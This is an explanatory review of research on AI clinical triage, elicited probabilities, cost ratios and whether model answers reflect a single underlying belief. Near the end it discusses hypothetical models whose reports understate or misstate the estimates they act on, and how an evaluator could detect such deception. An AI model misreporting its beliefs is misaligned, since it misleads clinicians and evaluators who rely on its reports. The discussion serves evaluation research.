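On the main set, ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies by default, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. The models' elicited probabilities ranked the patients well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Yamin and colleagues therefore hypothesised that the differences in performance came mostly from implicit priorities rather than diagnostic ability.

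The AUROCs are less certain than they would be with 576 independent cases. If a model gives all 16 variants of a vignette the same probability, its AUROC depends on only 128 comparisons, each between one of the four emergency vignettes and one of the 32 others. A model that ranked one emergency below six non-emergencies and made no other mistake would still have an AUROC of 0.95. So a model with a score at the bottom of the range could have badly underestimated the asthma patient's risk.

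On the expanded set, AUROCs at high reasoning were lower, between 0.88 and 0.94. This is unsurprising, because the borderline patients are hard to tell apart from those who can wait a day. In its published answers on this set, ChatGPT Health caught about 42% of the emergencies, nearly half of them textbook cases.

The default cost ratios implied by the models' decisions varied with the model and its reasoning level, from a moderate to a strong priority on avoiding missed emergencies. A clinic that switched to a lower reasoning level to save money could therefore change its triage policy without intending to.

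Stating a cost ratio of 5 or 10 led GPT-5-mini with reasoning to catch a much larger share of emergencies. Yamin and colleagues report that the share rose by roughly 50% on the main set, with no increase in unnecessary referrals, and by roughly 30% on the expanded set, with only a marginal increase. Across all the models, the stated ratios produced decisions along most of the ROC curve, up to a point where the models caught nearly every emergency.

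### Requested and recovered cost ratios

The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated cost ratios closely over most of the range when they could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 did so even at its minimal reasoning level. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the stated ratios. Their implied ratios stayed high, so they kept referring patients even when told that an unnecessary visit was far worse than a missed emergency.

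The two Claude models always moved in the requested direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Suppose a model with a default ratio of 4 moves only halfway to the requested ratio on a log scale. If the requested ratio is 100, the model uses 20, which gives a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.01, so it keeps a patient with a probability of 0.03 at home when it should refer them. If the requested ratio is 0.1, the model uses 0.63, which gives a threshold of 0.61 instead of 0.91, so it refers a patient with a probability of 0.70 when it should keep them at home. A tendency to stay near the default would explain both mistakes, whereas general caution would explain only the second.

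Threshold estimates are also less reliable at extreme ratios. At a ratio of 100, only patients with a probability below 0.01 should stay at home, and a model that rounds its probabilities may report few numbers that low. If it then refers nearly everyone, its decisions show that its threshold is low but not exactly how low.

The threshold prompts gave similar results. Most models that could reason acted close to the stated threshold, while those without reasoning generally kept a low threshold even when the prompt set it at 0.83 or 0.91. The small models failed even when the prompt gave them the threshold, so converting costs into a threshold isn't their only difficulty. They may not have compared their probability with the threshold, or they may have raised their estimate of the risk when asked to decide.

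It is harder to tell whether the Claude models follow thresholds better than cost ratios. The threshold prompts leave out the two most extreme ratios. Also, if a model acts on a ratio of 6 when the prompt specifies 10, its threshold is 0.14 instead of 0.09, a difference that looks small on a chart of thresholds. A fair comparison would use the same ratios and the same scale for both prompts.

Yamin and colleagues also checked how often each decision agreed with the model's elicited probability and implied cost ratio. Agreement was generally between 80% and 100%, even for models that ignored the instructions. Many patients' probabilities were probably far from any plausible threshold, so decisions about them would agree with a wide range of cost ratios.

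### A threshold applied outside the model

A hospital can apply its priorities outside the model by using only the belief prompt and having an ordinary program refer every patient whose probability is above a fixed threshold. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the right threshold is 1/(1 + r). Because most of the models were poorly calibrated, Yamin and colleagues instead chose each model's threshold using cases with known answers.

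For each candidate threshold, they counted the missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals it would produce, multiplied the missed emergencies by the target cost ratio, and added the unnecessary referrals. The threshold with the lowest total is best for that model. The following invented example has 100 patients, a target ratio of 5 and a model that underestimates high risks.

| Elicited probability | Patients | Actual emergencies | Total cost if the program refers this group and those above it |
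|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 7 | 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 6 | 17 + 5 × 1 = 22 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 36 + 5 × 0 = 36 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0 | 86 + 5 × 0 = 86 |

The formula gives a threshold of 0.17, at which the program would refer only the first group, for a loss of 38. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 reduces the loss to 22, because 30% of the patients given a probability of 0.10 actually have an emergency. The hospital still considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary visit, but it has to act as if it were nine times as bad to correct for the model's low probabilities. Yamin and colleagues call this adjusted ratio of 9 the best fixed utility ratio, and suggest that a hospital could either put it in the prompt or apply the 0.10 threshold in a program.

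The program is the better choice when the model responds weakly to instructions, as the Claude models did at the extremes. It treats patients with the same probability the same way, and staff can change the threshold without testing a new prompt. Putting the adjusted ratio in the prompt works only if the model follows it closely.

Designers of conventional triage tools already work this way. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* describes a statistical model for an app that identifies, before patients reach hospital, who needs specialised trauma care. In the validation data, 29.6% of severely injured patients had not been sent to such care. The model could lower this to 14.8% with an over-triage rate of 35%, or to 8.7% with a rate of 50%. A local trauma service can choose between these options based on how many beds it has.

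A fixed threshold has its own drawbacks. To choose it, the hospital needs reviewed cases that resemble its future patients, including enough emergencies, and it must choose again if the model or the patients change. The threshold also can't separate patients who get the same probability. In the diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions contained information about the patients that their reported probabilities left out, so a program that uses only the probability loses that information.

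Yamin and colleagues chose their thresholds and scored them on the same cases, so their results show how well the method could do at best. The main set has four emergency vignettes, so the best threshold could depend largely on the probability a model gives to one asthma patient. A hospital would need to test its threshold on new scenarios, not just more variants of the same ones.

### How much of the failure was a matter of priorities

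Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals can explain much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies when the prompt told it to weigh missed emergencies more heavily, which supports this conclusion. But they also found that ChatGPT Health fell below the ROC curve implied by GPT-5-mini's probabilities, meaning that it caught fewer emergencies than those probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate.

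A change of priorities can't account for that gap, because it only moves a decision-maker along the curve. The AUROC gives a minimum size for the gap. Let s be the share of emergencies that a model would catch at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The ROC curve never falls, so the area under its first tenth is at most 0.10 × s, and the area under the rest is at most 0.90:

AUROC ≤ 0.10 × s + 0.90

An AUROC of 0.95 therefore requires s to be at least 0.50, and an AUROC of 0.97 requires at least 0.70. If GPT-5-mini's AUROC were 0.97, at least 22 of the 52 percentage points of missed emergencies would have a cause other than the choice of threshold. The gain that Yamin and colleagues report from stating costs is also hard to explain by the choice of threshold alone. Catching far more emergencies with no more false alarms looks more like moving up to the curve from below than moving along it.

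The service's decisions also don't look like a good way to save resources. On the main set, the service caught about 31 emergencies and made about 51 unnecessary referrals. Referring no one would miss those 31 emergencies but avoid all 51 unnecessary referrals, so the service's decisions are better only if a missed emergency is at least 1.65 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A hospital that cared more about unnecessary referrals than about missed emergencies would do better on these cases by referring no one.

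The service may have been inconsistent, as Yamin and colleagues suggest. It sent 11 of the 16 variants of the ketoacidosis patient with laboratory results to the emergency department and advised waiting for the other five, although all 16 had the same symptoms and results. The service's system prompt (the hidden instructions it gave the model) and safeguards could also have changed the model's estimates and priorities, but OpenAI has not disclosed them. Among the models tested, GPT-5-mini with reasoning matched the service's published decisions most often, which supports using it as a stand-in but doesn't show that the two systems are the same.

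A model with a high AUROC could also miss emergencies because its probabilities are too low. Suppose a model refers anyone at 0.20 or above but reports 0.15 for the asthma patient, whose true risk is 0.60. It keeps the patient at home, even though its threshold implies a cost ratio of 4, which gives considerable weight to missed emergencies. Its AUROC could still be perfect if it gives every non-emergency a lower probability than every emergency. An analyst who looked only at the ranking and the missed patient would blame the model's priorities. This is a realistic possibility, because Yamin and colleagues found that weaker models used a compressed range of probabilities. Publishing the probabilities for the four emergency vignettes alongside the default thresholds would show how often it happened.

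The answer options also differed. ChatGPT Health could choose "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", while the models in the triage study could only answer yes or no to the emergency department. Neither format has an exact option for same-day care, so a model that would recommend it may choose the 24–48 hour option in one and "yes" in the other.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter. They gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances. They varied whether the patient wrote in the original structured style or more naturally, and whether the model chose one of the four levels or answered in its own words. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

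| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Natural | One of four levels | 21% |
| Natural | Free text | 50% |

With natural messages and free-text answers, the judges had classified the advice in every miss as "within 24–48 hours". Both judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the six models tested. The models had typically told these patients to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. This advice depends on what the patient finds out next, so neither the four levels nor a yes-or-no answer captures it fully. The results don't prove that the advice was equally good in every format, because each answer came from a separate run.

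They also give reason to doubt that format explains everything. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed that format, not the models' ability, drove the failures. That claim relied partly on an asthma patient. Three models nearly always under-triaged this patient when they had to pick a level, but always recommended the emergency department when they answered in free text. The team narrowed the claim when the later experiment with the original vignettes suggested the opposite.

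A related study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), examined the internal activity of three small open models. Simple classifiers could identify the emergencies from this activity while the models processed the patient's description, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in both answer formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the model had to produce a letter for one of the four levels. A wrong answer could therefore arise when a model turns its assessment into a letter, even if the assessment and the priorities are sound. These models are much smaller than the ones in the triage study, so the result is only suggestive for GPT-5-mini.

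The correct answers are open to dispute. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department immediately. The asthma case accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, and without it the service missed 5 of 32 emergencies, or 16%. A conclusion about AI triage shouldn't depend so heavily on one patient, even though one physician's opinion doesn't overturn the judgement of three.

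Asking GPT-5-mini the original four-level question, with and without stated costs, would separate the effect of the format from that of priorities. Nobody can repeat the test on the service itself, because *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a redesigned version that runs on newer models. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) had already reported that one of these models is better at recognising when a patient may need urgent care. That improvement could come from better estimates or from greater caution, and the rate of unnecessary referrals would help to tell which.

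*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage and over-triage rates for three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and over-triaged 5.3%, compared with 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. If the models had differed only in their priorities, those that missed more urgent cases should have raised fewer false alarms. The over-triage rates are too close together to rank the models, but they show no sign of this trade-off. A prompt that treats missed emergencies as more serious might reduce Grok's misses, but Grok would probably make more unnecessary referrals than ChatGPT would at the same under-triage rate.

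## Whether one belief lies behind all the answers

The analyst sends each prompt in a fresh context, then combines the answers as though a single degree of belief had produced them all. Every implied cost ratio depends on this assumption, which would be wrong if the model formed one estimate when asked for a number and another when asked for advice.

The tests of sufficiency and monotonicity compare a reported probability with one kind of decision. Smolin and Wilder instead asked models many different questions about the same event and checked whether a single hidden number could explain all the answers. Whether that number should be called a belief is partly a philosophical question.

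### What would count as a belief

According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing them to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1981 that any such system "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the view to language models. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, this means looking for something whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, regardless of how it works inside.

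In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder adds that predictability alone isn't enough to attribute beliefs to something. People can predict a clock without attributing beliefs to it. The prediction has to come from what a rational agent with those beliefs would do. Without some standard of rationality, an analyst could explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs. For example, if a model referred only patients with even-numbered ages, the analyst could say it believes that even ages are dangerous.

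Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs, because language models do little except produce text, may have no preferences, and can't collect the winnings from a bet. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

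- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and stays the same when someone rephrases the sentence.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way an agent relies on beliefs, to determine its output.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. Other researchers had trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones, and reached over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. To test whether the model uses a representation that a probe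 finds, a researcher can alter that representation and see whether the model's answers get worse.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more sceptical. They think scientists mean it literally when they say that a model is 75% confident, and they find it plausible that models have such states, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that the usual measurements might be wrong even if the states exist:

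- A reported number is one random draw from the many the model could have produced, so it may not match the model's confidence.
- The frequency of an answer over repeated trials depends on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature. Using the settings from training avoids this distortion, but nobody has explained why the frequencies should then equal the model's confidence.
- The probability of the word "Yes" leaves out other ways to agree, such as "sure", and there is no obvious way to count "probably". It also changes when the question is worded differently.

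The first objection applies directly to the belief prompt, but an analyst can meet it by treating each reply as a noisy measurement.

Another objection is that language models learn to reproduce human conversation, so they might only be imitating someone who has beliefs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, points out that this explanation doesn't arise for animals, which don't learn to show pain by copying others in pain. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, distinguishes the bare model, a function that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, from the systems that people build around it. In his view, the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as those systems become more sophisticated.

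Human beliefs are an imperfect standard too. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue on a statistics blog, an audience member objects to using the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how an experimenter asks for them and don't always explain their decisions.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model sees only what an innocent player would know. In the third, it reads the materials from a social-science survey experiment and predicts which of two conditions had the higher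 average response.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model answered sixteen questions about every case and reasoned in writing before each answer. The table shows the kidney version.

| Type of question | Number | What the model had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | The probability that the patient has the disease |
| Other probability questions | 2 | A choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely"; a choice among five ranges of probability |
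| Decision without priorities | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Whether to screen, if screening is right at a probability of at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | Whether to screen, if a missed case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as a needless screening |
| Bet | 4 | Whether to accept a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |

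The last three rows form four matched sets. For example, the 10% threshold, the cost ratio of 9 and the bet that gains 9 points all favour acting when the probability is at least 0.10.

### Inferring the hidden belief

Smolin and Wilder represent the belief about each case by a hidden, or *latent*, number z between 0 and 1. They assume that every answer depends on z and on chance. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

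log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

where logit(z) = log[z/(1 − z)], the log-odds of the event according to the belief. The number β_j measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief and must be positive, so that a higher belief always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act and not to act when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j. Converting this back into a probability gives the fitted decision threshold.

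For the numerical report, they use a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is z, and its variance is

z(1 − z) / (φ + 1)

A higher φ means more precise reports. If z is 0.20 and φ is 15, the reports have a standard deviation of 0.10, which is about the spread in the diagnosis experiments. For five-option questions, the formula resembles the one for decisions but has four cut-points instead of one.

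Given z, the formulas treat the sixteen answers as independent. Anything the answers have in common must therefore come through z. The analysis then has three steps:

1. Use one set of cases to estimate α_j, β_j, φ and the cut-points, along with how common each value of z is.
2. For each new case, use some of the answers to work out which values of z are likely.
3. Predict the remaining answers from those values and compare them with what the model actually answered.

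A simplified example shows how the second and third steps work. Suppose z can only be 0.10 or 0.30, both equally common, and β_j is 2 for every decision. If the model's thresholds match the stated ones, it screens patients with these probabilities:

| Stated threshold | If z is 0.10 | If z is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Suppose the model screens a patient at the first two thresholds. The probability of this is 0.94 × 0.75 = 0.71 if z is 0.30, but only 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.08 if z is 0.10. The analyst can therefore be about 90% sure that z is 0.30, and would predict that the model screens at the third threshold with probability 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.38.

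The method would have failed if the answers had no common source, because some of them would then be useless for predicting the others. It would also have failed if a model used one estimate for reporting numbers and another for making decisions, because two latent numbers should then predict its answers better than one. The test depends on the formulas being simple. With complicated enough formulas, a single number could encode any behaviour, for example by listing the sixteen answers in its first sixteen digits.

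### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder first inferred z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success with the *concordance index*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly. For yes-or-no answers it equals the AUROC, so random guessing scores 0.5.

For the most capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and results broadly improved with general capability. Adding a second latent number made no detectable difference, and neither did replacing the straight lines in the formulas with more flexible curves. The assumption that one estimate lies behind all the answers is therefore approximately right for capable models on these tasks.

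However, a high concordance shows only that the different answers rank the cases similarly. A model that judged kidney risk entirely by age would report higher probabilities for older patients and screen them more often, so its answers would predict each other well. An interpretationist could say that this model believes age determines the risk. The result therefore supports a single belief without showing that the belief is sensible.

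A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question that the analysis has never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder gave up the separate α_j and β_j for each decision and used one formula for all the thresholds, costs and bets:

log-odds of acting = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)]

Here τ_j is the threshold that the prompt states or implies. If α is zero, the model switches at exactly that threshold. They fitted the formula to two of the three wordings and predicted decisions in the third. Then they fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third, and finally did both at once.

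The predictions for the best models remained very accurate, with AUROCs close to 1 and 60% to 80% of the variation explained. This is stronger evidence than the first result because the formula predicts the decision from the belief and the stated threshold, without using data on how the model usually answers the new kind of question. The predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate, so an analyst would need examples of each kind of decision to predict what these models decide.

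Sixteen questions per patient would be too many for most purposes, so Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a single numerical report can do. If c₁ is the concordance when they infer z from that report alone, and c₁₅ is the concordance when they use every answer except the one they are predicting, the share of predictive performance that survives is

(c₁ − 0.5) / (c₁₅ − 0.5)

For example, concordances of 0.87 and 0.90 would give 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The best models scored over 90% on this measure, and weak models scored much less. For the best models, asking once for a probability therefore captures most of the information in their other answers about how they rank the cases. Some of the weaker results also cover fewer cases, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all sixteen answers followed the required format. Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf cases this way.

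### The same decision in three wordings

A model can rank patients consistently and still switch decisions at different probabilities when the wording changes. Suppose its belief about a patient is 0.15. It might correctly screen the patient when the prompt states a threshold of 0.10, but decline the equivalent bet because it accepts bets only above 0.25. An analyst who used the bets would infer a cost ratio of 3, although the payoffs correspond to a ratio of 9.

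Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted thresholds with the stated ones for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The two were closest for GPT-5.6 Terra, followed by Qwen and then Gemma. In weaker models, the thresholds also varied systematically between framings and were often higher for bets. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that the weaker models lack beliefs. In each framing, these models act more often when z is higher, so their decisions still seem to depend on a common estimate. But that estimate may not work like a probability that the model can compare with a stated threshold. A person can likewise be fairly sure which of two patients is at greater risk without knowing whether either risk is above 10%.

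Smolin and Wilder note that a higher threshold for bets could also be a form of risk aversion. Alternatively, the word "bet" alone might make the model cautious. The four-prompt procedure should therefore estimate a weak model's cost ratio in the wording its users will see.

The experiment has two limitations. First, every stated threshold is 33.3% or lower, so it doesn't test whether a model acts less often when false positives are the worse error. Second, the kidney prompt instructs the model to screen patients at or above the threshold but includes no instruction for the others. A model that screened a patient below the threshold would go against the rule's obvious meaning without strictly breaking it. The experiment-forecasting version avoids this by specifying what to do below the threshold.

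### The belief of a model and the belief of a conversation

Even if the answers fit a single belief, it isn't obvious what holds that belief, because the same model runs many conversations at once and its written reasoning can differ between them.

Smolin and Wilder studied this by *branching* conversations. They asked a model to reason about how likely the event was, without asking for a number, and saved the text. They then asked for a probability several times, starting from the same saved text each time. For each of 30 cases per domain, they generated five pieces of reasoning and drew five probabilities from each. This gave 750 probabilities per domain for each of the two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

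Probabilities that followed the same reasoning text varied less than probabilities that followed different texts. The reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance for a given case. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, fixing the reasoning would reduce it to 0.10 × √0.5, or about 0.07. Some of the variation that looks like random error in a model's reports therefore comes from the model reaching different conclusions in different conversations.

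In a second experiment, they asked all sixteen questions after each of twenty pieces of reasoning. They then predicted the decisions from the probability answers, and the probability answers from the decisions, using answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers from different reasoning still had considerable predictive value, so the model tends to hold similar beliefs across conversations. Answers from the same reasoning generally predicted better, sometimes substantially.

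This is a drawback of using fresh contexts. Suppose a model's probability for the man with red urine averages 0.20 across conversations. In one of them, the model reasons at length about his smoking history, arrives at 0.35, and refers him. An analyst who compares the referral with the average will infer a cost ratio of at least 4, but the decision shows only that the ratio is at least 1.86. Averaging more answers to the belief prompt won't help, because it improves the estimate of the model's typical belief, not of the belief behind that decision.

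Branching is a compromise in which the model reasons once, and the analyst then asks for the probability in one copy of the conversation and the decision in another. Neither answer can influence the other, but both follow from the same reasoning. However, a phrase in that reasoning, such as "the risk is low", could pull both answers in the same direction and make the model look more coherent than it otherwise would.

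Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what holds the belief. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Goldstein and Lederman reject the model itself because no single set of beliefs and desires adequately predicts everything it does across contexts. The hardware is a poor candidate because one chip can serve many conversations and one conversation can move between data centres.

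Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance a strong candidate, partly because a model carries far more than the visible text from one step of a conversation to the next. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels of information from earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views based on *personas*, the characters that models adopt. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues on interpretationist grounds that the characters in a conversation could have minds.

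The branching results show that beliefs are partly shared across conversations and partly specific to each, so they don't favour one candidate outright. The right choice also depends on what someone wants to predict. A hospital choosing a model needs the average belief, because it wants to know how the model will treat patients in general. Someone investigating why a particular patient received bad advice needs the belief in that conversation. If a hidden system prompt gives the model a persona, an analyst should include the persona in the belief prompt too, because a different persona might judge the same patient differently.

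### What answers alone cannot detect

The scale of z comes from the numerical reports, so the method can miss a model that halves the odds when it reports a probability but uses the original odds when it decides. Halving the odds subtracts log 2 from logit(z), but increasing each α_j by β_j × log 2 exactly offsets this. The decision formulas therefore fit just as well, and the concordance doesn't fall.

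The stated thresholds provide a partial check. If this model applies the thresholds correctly to its original estimates, it will appear to switch at the wrong probabilities:

| Stated threshold | Apparent threshold if reports halve the odds |
|---|---|
| 33.3% | 20% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

An analyst who found this pattern would know that something was wrong, but a model that reported honestly and was too eager to screen could also produce it. GPT-5.6 Terra probably has no such mismatch between its reports and decisions, because its thresholds were close to the stated ones. But if a model halved the odds in every answer about kidney disease, including its decisions, comparing its answers would not reveal this, because it would look like a coherent model that underestimates the risk.

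The philosophical accounts differ on what this model believes. An interpretationist would say it believes the lower probability, at least if its behaviour elsewhere also fits that probability. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards allow that the network may contain a more accurate estimate that its answers conceal.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found information inside models that the models' answers did not reflect. They gave multi-step arithmetic problems to five small model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In some problems, they replaced the model's earlier answer with a wrong one, for instance by multiplying it by ten. They trained probes to detect from the model's internal activity whether the earlier answer was wrong.

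The probes were almost perfect, with AUROCs above 0.98. They still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error that were absent from their training data, so they had learned more than how to recognise particular kinds. But the standard models never expressed doubt in their answers. When the prompt required a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale. Answers at both ends had about the same error rate, so stated confidence did not reveal what the probes found.

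It is less clear that the models had beliefs about the errors. The same probes were no better than chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step, the probes flagged far fewer errors, but the final answers didn't become more accurate. They conclude that the network contains information about the errors, not that the model uses it. This doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for belief, which requires use.

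Keeling and Street point out that a probe could predict which statements are true by detecting a desire instead of a belief, if the model happened to want true things more strongly. Only the representation's role in the model's behaviour can distinguish belief from desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues more generally that researchers can't identify attitudes such as belief with interpretability tools alone. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

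### Prediction as the purpose

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They reply that attributing beliefs to a model is useful if it predicts what the model will do in new circumstances. Wilder compares this to everyday psychology, in which we predict what other people will do from what they probably know and want, usually without knowing anything about their brains. If the same approach works for language models, people can understand and direct them more easily; otherwise, many ordinary ways of reasoning about these systems will fail.

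This reply is convincing for the four-prompt procedure, which is meant to explain and change decisions. A hospital that wants to know whether stating a cost ratio will lead to more referrals needs a number that predicts referrals, and it can check the predictions against new cases. It doesn't have to settle whether the number is a belief in the fullest sense.

The reply is weaker when the question is whether a model is honest. Smolin and Wilder note that deception means knowingly misleading someone, so a test for it has to establish what the model believes. If a model understated the risk of kidney disease in all sixteen answers, an evaluator could easily predict its answers to those questions but would infer the wrong belief. To detect the understatement, the evaluator would need a situation in which the model acts on its more accurate estimate, or evidence from inside the network that it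 uses such an estimate.

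## Training models to act on their stated probabilities

A hospital whose model ignores stated costs can either apply a threshold outside the model or retrain the model to apply the costs itself. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tried retraining six small open models, three each from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Organisations use models of this size when data must stay on their own computers or when a larger model would be too slow or expensive.

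### One decision in eight framings

The test cases come from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and hospital readmissions. Yamin and colleagues took ten records from each and turned selected details into prose, which gave them 200 cases. In one case, the uncertain event is whether a 27-year-old student drops out of university. The student entered with a rank of 120/200, has no scholarship, and passed none of their four first-semester or five second-semester courses.

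In one framing, the model chooses whether to intervene with academic support. Support costs 100, and the prompt gives the loss from an unsupported dropout as 1,100. Missing a dropout therefore costs 1,000 more than supporting the student, while unnecessary support costs 100, so the model should intervene when the probability of dropout exceeds 100/1,100, or about 0.091. The prompt never states this threshold.

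Each case appears in eight framings and with five pairs of costs, which give thresholds of 0.09, 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 and 0.91. The framings fall into four classes based on how they present the payoffs.

| Class | Framing | The student's case at a threshold of 0.091 |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention | Pay 100 for support, or risk a loss of 1,100 |
| Protective action | Insurance | Pay a premium of 100, or risk an uninsured loss of 1,100 |
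| Hedge or offset | Betting | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the student drops out, or decline |
| Hedge or offset | Trading | Pay 100 for a contract that makes 1,000 if the student drops out, or pass |
| Sure or contingent payment | Contingency | Take a flat fee of 100, or be paid 1,100 only if the student drops out |
| Sure or contingent payment | Holdout | Sell for 100 today, or wait for 1,100 that comes only if the student drops out |
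| Abstract ratio | Loss ratio | Wrongly holding back costs ten times as much as wrongly acting |
| Abstract ratio | Utility ratio | Rightly acting earns ten times as much as rightly holding back |

With two repetitions of each combination, there are 16,000 decision prompts. The framings are mathematically equivalent, but some are easier to misread. The intervention prompt mentions the same loss of 1,100 twice, once as the loss that support averts and once as the result of doing nothing. A model that counts it twice will put the cost of a missed dropout at 2,100 and use a threshold of 0.045. Some errors could therefore come from misreading the scenario rather than from failing to weigh the costs.

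### Two measures of failure

Every reply to a decision prompt gives a probability, p′, followed by an action. Yamin and colleagues compare p′ with the reference belief, p_E, which is the five-answer mean described earlier. They then check the action against p′:

- belief distortion = average of |p′ − p_E|
- belief-conditional decision error = share of decisions that differ from the best action at p′

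Suppose a model's reference belief for the student is 0.70, and it gives these invented replies under four pairs of costs:

| False-positive cost : false-negative cost | Threshold | Probability in the reply | Action | Change from 0.70 | Contradicts its own reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 0.09 | 0.85 | intervene | 0.15 | no |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | hold | 0.00 | yes |
| 10 : 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | hold | 0.10 | no |
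| 10 : 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | intervene | 0.25 | no |

The belief distortion is 0.125 and the decision error is 25%. The last reply shows why both measures are necessary. It is consistent, since intervening is the right action at 0.95, but the model should have held back given its original probability of 0.70, and only the belief distortion reflects this problem.

Random variation alone produces some distortion. This chance level is about 0.087 for the spread of 0.10 used earlier. Yamin and colleagues measure the actual spread by repeating prompts with a different random seed, and they remove the chance level in squares, because independent errors add up that way:

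excess distortion = √(distortion² − chance level²)

Yamin and colleagues set the excess to zero if the distortion is below the chance level. In the example, the excess is √(0.125² − 0.087²), or about 0.09. The formula is exact if the real shifts are normally distributed around zero. If the costs raised every probability by exactly 0.10, the formula would give about 0.08. Yamin and colleagues therefore use the chance level as a reference point and don't claim to recover the true distortion.

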